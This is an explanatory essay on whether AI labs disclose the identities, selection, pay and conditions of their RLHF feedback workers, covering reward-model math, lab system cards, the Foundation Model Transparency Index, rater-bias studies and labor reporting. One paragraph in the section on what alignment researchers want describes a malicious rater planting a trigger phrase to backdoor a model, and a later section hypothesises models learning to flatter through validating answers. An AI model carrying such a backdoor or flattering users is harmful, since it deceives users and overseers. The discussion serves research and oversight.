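# Should AI labs disclose who their human feedback workers are and how they work?

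## What have AI labs disclosed about their human feedback workers?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. At this stage it can continue a paragraph, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers. Feedback workers are the people paid to make these judgments. They pick the better of two answers, rate answers on a scale, correct mistakes, or write good answers themselves. Researchers also call them annotators, raters, labelers or crowdworkers.

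Alignment researchers outside the labs, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, want to know whose judgments a model has learned from and how the lab chose those people. Labor researchers want to know what feedback workers earn, where they live and what protections they have. The leading labs have published little about any of this, and the fullest accounts date from 2022.

### How the judgments enter the model

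The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version OpenAI made famous, workers first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to one prompt, and workers rank them from best to worst. The developer uses many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt with a single number. Finally, the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because training for the score without limit tends to produce answers that score well but read badly.

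If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), it predicts that a worker will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the worker picks A, a one-point lead for A means about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the workers' actual choices as closely as possible.

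Notice that the worker appears nowhere in the formula. A thousand choices by ten people go in exactly as a thousand choices by a thousand people would, and where workers disagree the scores end up somewhere between them. So even someone with a full copy of the finished model could not look up who supplied the judgments. That information exists only in the records of the developer and its suppliers. (Labs also use AI feedback, in which a model makes some of the comparisons, often by written principles. This changes how many human judgments a lab needs, but the human part is no easier to see from outside.)

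### From lab to vendor to worker

Some feedback workers are on a lab's own staff, but labs also buy the work from vendors (companies or platforms such as Scale AI, Turing and Mercor). The lab supplies the instructions and the material to judge. The vendor recruits, manages and pays the workers, assigns their tasks, and returns their choices to the lab as rows in a dataset.

Under this arrangement, a lab knows what instructions it wrote, but the vendor knows the wages and the countries, and the lab may know those only as far as its contract requires. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) quotes Anthropic's standard supplier contract, which is an example of how a lab can set standards for workers it does not employ. A contractor that supplies crowd work must meet the "minimum expectations" in Anthropic's wellbeing standards and must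 "consider implementing" the best practices, though it may decide against them.

### The accounts of 2022

The best-known early disclosure is *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), in which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers favored those whose labels agreed with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts and asked them for which groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

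If I could keep only one fact from that account to help someone understand the model, I would keep the screening.

 Choosing people because they agree with the researchers narrows the range of opinion before training begins, and no table of nationalities would reveal it.

The same paper includes a table of contractor demographics. Ouyang and colleagues sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them, fewer than half, answered. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35. With so few answers, one person moves each figure by about five percentage points, and the contractors who didn't answer may have differed from those who did. The researchers also asked whether the contractors felt fairly paid. About nine in ten agreed and nobody disagreed, but their answers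 don't show how much they were paid.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a comparable account in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They recruited workers through Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money. Unlike OpenAI's researchers, they did not screen workers for agreement with themselves. They spot-checked the quality of workers' writing, and later found that workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The paper reports the workers' education and ethnicity, and 68% were white. It, too, gives far more detail on who the workers were than on what they earned.

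Both papers were therefore more useful to alignment researchers than to labor researchers. They also described research projects with a few dozen core workers, who are easier to survey than a workforce spread across several vendors.

### What the labs publish now

Labs now put most of what they disclose about a model into its system card, a document on the model's training, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and has two sentences about crowd workers. Anthropic says it "partners with data work platforms" whose workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behavior). It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and that commit to safe workplaces under its wellness standards. The passage doesn't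 name the platforms, give the workers' number, pay or countries, or explain how they are selected.

The wording has changed a little since the Claude 4 card of 2025, which Stanford CRFM quotes at length. In that card, Anthropic named the contract that contained the wellness standards, its Inbound Services Agreement, which was available on the company's website. The 2026 card refers only to "our procurement contracts". In 2025 Anthropic also listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of its training data. The corresponding 2026 list has public information from the internet, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data (data generated by other models). Private datasets may well cover the same purchases, but the list no longer shows that people worked on them. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful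 differences between the opening section of its card, where this material normally appears, and earlier versions.

OpenAI published its contractors' nationalities in 2022, but it disclosed less in its 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, models that newer ones have since replaced. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company wrote that its training data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This phrase covers customers, paid workers and OpenAI's own staff, so readers can't tell how much came from each.

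In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Ilias Chalkidis systematically surveyed the public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The developers mostly documented their annotation methods, such as whether annotators ranked answers or wrote them, and disclosed much less about the annotators' selection and background. One plausible explanation is that labs see annotation methods as engineering, which belongs in a technical report, and see the annotators as a procurement matter.

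### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed comparison between companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.) The researchers score each company on what it has made public, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. A company that behaves badly can still score well if it describes its behavior.

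Seven of the 100 indicators in the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covered data labor: whether the developer used human labor, who employed the workers, where they were, what they earned, what instructions they received, what protections they had, and which third parties took part. In 2023, the ten companies together earned 17% of the available labor points. The average company scored 37 out of 100 overall that year and 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports.

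Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote the list of indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Three of the new indicators cover the sources of human-made data, the instructions the developer gave, and "Data laborer practices". For the last of these, a company must cover its five largest sources of human-generated data. For each source, it must give the pay in dollars or local currency, name any country that is home to at least a quarter of the workers, and describe any labor protections. In the researchers' invented model answer, a company has an in-house team in the United States paid $20 an hour and a vendor whose workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month.

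An answer like that would satisfy many labor researchers. An alignment researcher would learn roughly where the workers are but little else, since the indicator does not cover age, education, ethnicity, political views or expertise. It also does not cover how a lab selects its workers, which Stephen Casper and colleagues included in their 2023 list of proposed RLHF disclosures.

Anthropic did not earn the point. The graders acknowledged "significant information" about labor protections, including the wellbeing standards, but found nothing on compensation, and the indicator gives no partial credit. Anthropic told them that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and called further details proprietary. It also missed the point for instructions, because Stanford CRFM could not tell whether the RLHF instructions Anthropic had published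 in earlier research were still in use.

OpenAI earned none of the three points. It submitted its own report to the Index, and Stanford CRFM shows the entries for sources, instructions and labor practices as "Not disclosed". Midjourney, Mistral and xAI cannot have earned the labor point either, because they scored zero on all twelve data acquisition indicators, including that one.

That group also takes in web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data. The 13 companies averaged 31% on it:

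| Company | Data acquisition score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% |
| Writer | 58% |
| Google | 33% |
| Meta | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Alibaba | 17% |
| Amazon | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 17% |
| OpenAI | 8% |
| Midjourney | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% |
| xAI | 0% |

These percentages are a poor guide to how open the labs are about their workers. Anthropic scored 25% because it earned three of twelve points, for listing its methods of acquiring data, identifying its web crawler and telling users how it uses their data. OpenAI earned its single point for identifying its crawler. Google and Meta each earned four points, but the totals don't show which four.

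Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM earned the labor practices point by stating that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data", so the graders had no pay or protections to ask about. Wan and colleagues infer from the wide spread of scores on data and computing power that companies largely choose how much to reveal. That seems right for computing power, where IBM had figures to publish. But IBM's full marks on labor do not show that a company with thousands of feedback workers could describe them as easily, because IBM reported having none.

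A developer can also earn the point without describing any workers, by disclosing that it does not know its data laborers' conditions. More generally, Wan and colleagues usually give credit when a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure. There is a case for these rules, since it is useful to learn that a lab has never asked its vendors about wages. But a reader who sees only the score cannot tell a lab that published its pay rates from one that said it did not know its workers' conditions.

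Scores from different years are even harder to compare. The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the index also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and only nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. Participation also dropped. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to write the first draft from public documents, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. The labor scores can't be compared directly between the two editions because seven points became three, with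 pay, location and protections combined into one.

Human labor was one of three areas in which companies released the most new information in 2024, but Wan and colleagues explain that several companies had clarified that they used no human labor. Such a statement is useful if true, but it raises a company's labor score without providing any information about workers.

A report of no new human-generated data can also be true only in a narrow sense. IBM reported none in 2025, but it listed "Scale" among the companies from which it licenses data, presumably Scale AI, whose business is human labeling. IBM also generated synthetic training data with other developers' models, including two of Mistral's Mixtral models. IBM's answer does not cover any people who labeled the licensed data or gave feedback on the Mixtral models, and Mistral scored no points for data acquisition in the Index.

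## Does it matter to a model's behavior who gives the feedback and how they work?

Facts about feedback workers help outsiders judge a model only if those facts affect what the model does. On contested subjects, people's backgrounds clearly affect their judgments and have a smaller effect on models trained on those judgments. For pay, hours and fatigue, the case is mostly an argument about what effects to expect.

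### What alignment researchers want to know

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists details of RLHF that labs should disclose to the public, auditors or both. Each detail could reveal a particular risk.

How a lab selects and trains its workers matters because they might be malicious, unrepresentative or incapable. A malicious worker could prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the phrase later triggers bad behavior in the finished model. It is unclear how feasible this is in RLHF, though a similar attack on a related kind of training needed very few examples. Unrepresentative workers could pull a model toward the views of a narrow group. Incapable workers could miss serious errors. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking AI-written summaries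 missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

The list also covers how the lab ran the work:

- **How the lab chose the examples.** They may not resemble what users ask, or may include too few deliberately difficult cases. If they came from a public app, someone could have planted bad data.
- **What type of feedback people gave.** A bare choice between two answers may carry too little information.
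- **How the lab checked quality, and how consistent the raters were.** This would show whether its quality control was effective.

The list does not include pay, which Casper and colleagues discuss in a separate paragraph on social and economic equity. There they cite reporting that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for distressing work. A lab could therefore disclose everything on the list without telling labor researchers what its workers earned.

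Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models and found that only nine documented their workers well. Most of the 50 papers used fewer than 100 people, and the work was very unevenly spread. In Anthropic's 2022 project, 20 people gave 80% of the feedback, and in another project five people gave half of it. Kirk and colleagues want every judgment to carry a pseudonymous ID for the person who made it, and developers to publish workers' backgrounds as far as privacy allows.

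### How the mix of raters changes the scores

Suppose 80% of a lab's raters belong to group X, whose members prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time. The other 20% belong to group Y, whose members prefer A 25% of the time. If every rater makes the same number of comparisons, A wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the comparisons.

A reward model has to score A higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, to predict that 65%. If the lab had hired equal numbers from each group, A would have won half the comparisons and the gap would be zero, even with no change in anyone's opinion.

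The result can reverse when some workers do much more than others. If X still makes up 80% of the workforce but a few very busy members of Y supply 80% of the comparisons, A wins only 35% of them, and the gap is 0.62 in favor of B. Someone looking only at a table of everyone on the payroll would wrongly expect A to win, which is a good reason to attach worker IDs to the judgments.

The next stage of training can turn a modest gap into a strong tendency. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealized version of RLHF in which training multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With λ = 1, a gap of 0.62 nearly doubles the odds. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by almost 500, so a model that was equally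 likely to give A or B would now give A more than 99% of the time, even though more than a third of the judgments favored B.

Rater demographics predict a shift only when combined with each group's preferences on the question at hand, which in this example are the 75% and 25% rates of preferring A. If both groups preferred A 65% of the time, the mix of raters would make no difference. If a lab published only its 80/20 split, nobody could use it to calculate the size of the shift, or even its direction.

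Asking an AI model to answer as a member of each group is an unreliable way to get those preferences. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave AI judges demographic profiles and compared their ratings with those of real people. On politeness, only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the group's actual direction, about what chance would produce.

### Evidence from people's judgments

Real groups differ, though usually by less than X and Y. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the most ambitious early attempt to record the differences. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first described their backgrounds and values. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on subjects they chose, and scored the answers.

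The participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on whether value alignment mattered, and their ratings for it varied widely around an average of 54. Participants' backgrounds also had some influence on which subjects they raised, although people of different backgrounds raised each one. This influence matters when workers write the prompts as well as judge the answers, because the choice of workers then affects which subjects the training covers.

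PRISM is also an example of the disclosure that Kirk and colleagues called for a year earlier. Each rating links to a pseudonymous profile, and the paper gives the pay (£9 an hour) and the average task time (70 minutes).

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings of AI answers to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Helpfulness ratings differed significantly only by age, not by gender, politics or ethnicity.

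People within each group disagreed a great deal too. Their agreement about what was toxic was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Knowing that a rater is a liberal or a woman is therefore not enough to predict most of that person's judgments.

Other research finds the same limits:

- *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, reports that gender, race, age and politics influence judgments on socially charged tasks. They do not consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.
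- *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five datasets. Demographics were strongly related to ratings of toxicity and politeness but only weakly to ratings of chatbot safety, even though the safety raters disagreed with one another a lot.
- *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

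Some of the positive findings may also overstate how much demographics matter. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that several studies predicted ratings better after adding demographic data, but never checked whether anonymous rater IDs would have helped as much. If so, the models may have been learning individual raters' habits.

### Evidence from trained models

Differences in workers' judgments may not carry over into the trained model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to look for such differences in finished models, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups in the United States. A similarity score of 1 meant that a model spread its answers across the options exactly as the group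 did.

OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, was about equally similar to very conservative people (0.772) and liberals (0.774). The later text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, scored 0.661 and 0.721, and the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people. It also tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, including more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals' answers varied. This resembles the λ = 0.1 case above, in which a majority view becomes almost the only view.

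OpenAI's feedback-trained models also leaned toward the views of educated and wealthy people. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the models without feedback training, so feedback training does not always produce this shift.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models resembled groups similar to the workers in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They did not conclude that the workers had caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data and workers behind its commercial models. Disclosing the workers' demographics alone would not have settled the question, though, since Casper and colleagues point to OpenAI's screening test as a likely source of bias.

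A cleaner test is to train the same model on different people's feedback. Ali and colleagues did this with seven fairly small models, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic in their answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and White participants' ratings gave a similar advantage over Black participants'.

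The experiment shows that changing the raters can measurably change a model, at least on prompts about gender. It does not rank the groups. Men, conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers more favorably on the qualities in question, so there was probably less for their feedback to correct. The results were also scored by another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, so "more emotionally aware" means more emotionally aware by that model's standards.

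The same experiment found larger effects from how the researchers handled disagreement among raters. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for unanimous ratings only. The reduction with unanimous ratings may be smaller partly because there was less data. Switching from majority votes to individual ratings made more than twice as much difference as switching from male to female raters. On this evidence, I would rather know how a lab handles disagreement than its raters' gender balance. Casper and colleagues include the handling of disagreement in their list, under the reward model rather than the workers.

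The starting model also affects behavior. Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same human preferences, favored "Freedom". They traced the difference to the original language models and found it surprisingly durable when they trained their own reward models. Even complete information about the raters would not reveal this influence.

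### Do working conditions change the feedback?

If poor conditions make feedback worse, alignment researchers have their own reason to ask about pay and hours. Casper and colleagues argue that workers paid per example have an incentive to rush. Limited time and fading attention lead to mistakes, and distressing material can make this worse. Some workers hand the task to a chatbot, so the lab pays for human judgment but gets another model's. These claims are sensible, and the paper cites earlier research for them, but it does not test them or measure their effect on a trained model.

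The harm from careless work depends on whether the errors are random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a simple model in which an annotator either judges an example properly or picks at random. If raters prefer response A to response B 75% of the time when they pay attention, but guess on 40% of comparisons, A wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65% of the time.

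Groups X and Y produced exactly that figure. Nobody could tell from the win rate alone whether a workforce had a dissenting minority or was tired and guessing. The two cases call for very different remedies, since dissent provides information about people's values and guessing doesn't. Records of who made each judgment, how long it took and whether the same person would repeat it could help to distinguish the two.

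Random guessing shrinks the gap between A and B but does not reverse it, and a lab can partly make up for it by buying more judgments. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer are harder to fix. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters strained by long exposure to stressful work may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, and that models then learn to give such answers.

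In their illustration, strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating answer. An even split becomes 53% to 47%, a score gap of about 0.12. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove this gap. Checking whether raters agree would not remove it either, because people under the same strain may well agree.

The paper is a proposal and has no data from raters. Its percentages are invented for illustration, and most of the evidence it cites about psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from people comparing chatbot answers. Its most direct testable prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that only labs and vendors hold. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose tests on public models,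 but a warm answer could equally come from a company's deliberate design.

The link between working conditions and model behavior is plausible, but none of this work shows how large it is. The evidence on raters' backgrounds is considerably better, because Ali and colleagues traced the differences into trained models.

### Which facts matter depends on what the raters are for

Suppose a lab discloses that its raters are mostly young graduates who often disagree with its researchers. Whether that is a problem depends on what the lab wanted from the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf.

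Coyne argues that a lab should use different roles for different questions. The examples below are Coyne's, and the last column follows from the paper's advice on choosing and checking raters.

| Role of the raters | Example | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | The designers' instructions, and how often raters matched their judgments |
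| Supply evidence about facts | Whether advice on a drug dose is correct | The raters' expertise, and how often they agreed |
| Supply evidence about community views | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable | How well the raters represent the community |
| Decide on the public's behalf | Whether to take a stance on a political controversy | How the lab drew a representative group, and whether it can overrule them |

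InstructGPT mostly belongs in the first row. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they chose workers accordingly. It is therefore better to ask whether users should accept the researchers' preferences than to criticize the workers as unrepresentative of the public.

Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 project as one that treats feedback as evidence, because it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The workers often disagreed with the researchers. That would be a poor result for a lab trying to extend its own judgment, but a lab trying to learn what a varied public thinks should perhaps expect it.

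When an AI gives feedback based on written principles, it matters who wrote the principles. If a lab's staff wrote them, the model largely reflects the staff's judgment, whatever the background of the remaining human raters. If a representative outside group chose them, the lab would need to disclose how it selected that group and how much freedom the group had.

Coyne also warns about labs that describe one role for raters in public and use another in practice. A lab might claim that its raters speak for the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. The public would then seem partly responsible for the model's behavior, although the staff had kept control. A demographic table could make the lab's claim more convincing, but the lab's rules for removing raters would show that it was false.

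## What is known about feedback workers' conditions, and would disclosure improve them?

Labor researchers want to know what feedback workers earn, whether or not pay affects the models. Because the labs publish so little, most of the evidence comes from journalists, unions, campaign groups and the workers themselves. Much of it covers data work in general, since the same vendors often handle rating, labeling and moderation. It shows low pay and weak protections in several countries. It is much less clear whether publicity improves conditions. Publicity has helped some workers sue and unionize, but others have lost work after it.

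### Why hidden work might be worse

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), the best-known statement of the labor case, describes a hypothetical Uber driver who has just shaved off his beard. His selfie no longer matches the photo on file, so the app flags his account. The company CrowdFlower sends both pictures to a woman at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, who must compare them before a timer runs out. She gets paid within minutes if her answer passes a check. Otherwise, she gets nothing and has no meaningful way to complain. The driver and his passenger never learn that she was involved.

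Gray and Suri argue that this arrangement removes much of the pressure an ordinary employer faces. Customers think software did the job. No employment law clearly fits people who depend on a platform but have no single employer. The platform earns its fees from the businesses that buy the work, so it can easily end up favoring them over the workers. Gray and Suri think on-demand work, though not bad in itself, easily becomes bad when the law doesn't define it and customers can't see it. Joan, a Houston woman they interviewed, made about $40 in a ten-hour day by labeling pictures that social media users had flagged as offensive.

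People who buy clothes and food, which also come from long supply chains, at least know that somebody made them. In MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, Gray says that companies selling contract labor as automation imply "there's really not a person working here at all", which also makes it harder for the workers to organize.

Julián Posada's *Platform Extractivism* (2026) follows Venezuelans who took up data work as their country's economy collapsed. Even researchers had trouble seeing these workers. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada recalls that a colleague studying web traffic to data-work platforms noticed that a lot of it came from Venezuela and couldn't explain why.

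Posada argues that the platforms profit from economic crisis, which makes the case for disclosure harder to make. If people accept bad terms because they have nothing better, publishing the terms doesn't give them an alternative. Disclosure would have to work through somebody with power over the vendor, such as a customer, a regulator or a union.

Disclosure would also have to cover the right facts. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers Inquiry* describes a project in which data workers document their own conditions. One Venezuelan worker said he was paid in gift cards that he had to exchange for usable money, which an hourly rate in dollars would not have revealed.

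### What TIME found in Kenya

The most famous evidence about pay comes from a TIME magazine article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). The article draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four employees of Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labelers in Kenya.

Casper and colleagues cite this reporting in their paper on RLHF, but it describes labeling toxic text rather than ranking ChatGPT's answers. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, many extremely graphic. Around three dozen workers, in three teams, labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could filter toxic text out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training data for later models. These labelers were data workers but not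 feedback workers, so their pay is not direct evidence about the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT.

The most junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They got about $70 a month extra because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. After tax this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. The people who checked their work could earn up to $2 an hour.

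Sama disputed much of the account:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

The two accounts differ greatly on workload. A worker has about two minutes for each passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight at 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. The accounts are closer on pay, at least for the lowest wages. Perrigo compares the wages with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour. Sama's own lowest figure is slightly below that, although it is after tax and the minimum wage is presumably before tax.

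OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Disclosing only that rate would have been truthful but would have badly misled readers about wages, so a useful disclosure has to state what workers receive.

A lab can also mislead unintentionally by repeating what its vendor has told it. In OpenAI's reply, a spokesperson said the company had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI's "previous understanding" was that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. If OpenAI had published that understanding in early 2022, it would have looked like a good disclosure. Yet all four workers told Perrigo that the work had left them mentally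 scarred, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual counseling.

### Evidence from the United States and Europe

Low pay also occurs in rich countries. In September 2025, AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group, published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Median pay among those surveyed was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they worked every week. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

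The hourly wage leaves out time spent waiting for tasks. Two thirds of the workers waited at least three hours a week, and 26% waited more than eight. Only 30% were paid when there was nothing to do. Someone who works the median 29 hours at the median wage of $15 and waits another eight hours unpaid makes $435 in 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A lab that disclosed the $15 wage could also leave out the unpaid waiting.

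The survey is evidence that these problems exist in the United States, at vendors including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, but it doesn't show how common they are across the industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested it on union members, then spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The sample also mixes AI trainers with search raters, technical writers and content moderators. Some figures rest on very few people. Only 22 respondents had worked out their true hourly pay, and 73% of them believed it had at times fallen below the minimum wage.

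SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, makes a similar complaint about data work worldwide. Its *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) calls the work essential but "largely precarious and invisible".

The newest dispute is about surveillance. In October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* concerns Scale's platform Outlier, where freelancers do feedback work in the strict sense, writing prompts and ranking answers. noyb puts the workforce at more than 900,000. A sociologist who worked with noyb argues that the surveillance "only thrives because of its deliberate lack of transparency."

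*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grievances: advertising and analytics trackers that run while people work, repeated face scans to verify identity, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the French complaint alleges one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that its tools prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and keep payments accurate. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

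Fraud is a problem on the platform. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a WhatsApp group whose organizer, using a Kenyan phone number, offered "verified Outlier accounts" based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Another man with a Kenyan number wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him. This gives Scale a reason to check identities, though not to let advertising companies' trackers run. It also means a vendor could report its workers' countries honestly and still be wrong. Someone in Nairobi may be working through an account registered in Madrid for a share of the pay, and that person would be missing from both the labor statistics and the demographics.

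### What the workers ask for

Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, mental health care and benefits, and for an end to harsh nondisclosure agreements. *"AI Is African Intelligence"* (Koebler, 2026) includes an account by its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, of spending eight hours a day labeling pornography for an AI company, then working a second job posing as sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

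Only the last of the association's demands is about information. It would let workers describe their own jobs, but would not require labs to publish anything. That might be more useful than a paragraph in a system card, because workers know about problems, such as unpaid waiting and refused counseling, that a lab may never hear of. It would also help individual workers. A US worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that nondisclosure agreements hurt résumés because applicants can't describe what they did.

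US workers also want to know what standards they must meet and why they are suspended, which neither alignment researchers nor labor researchers usually include on their lists. In the same survey, 86% said the standards for staying in good standing at work were somewhat or very unclear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, and 88% of those suspended went unpaid during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, wants platforms to explain suspensions: "we deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood." A company could give this information privately to the worker concerned without publishing anything.

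Many of the raters on Google products work through GlobalLogic, which employs some of them directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms. People doing similar work can therefore have different rights to holidays and sick pay. One worker recalled that the manager in charge of the Google rating projects warned them to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. Another, at Digitive, which supplies workers to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that sensitive material harmed their well-being but that they could lose the job for complaining. If workers risk their jobs by complaining, having someone else publish the facts could protect them, as long as those facts can't be traced to one person.

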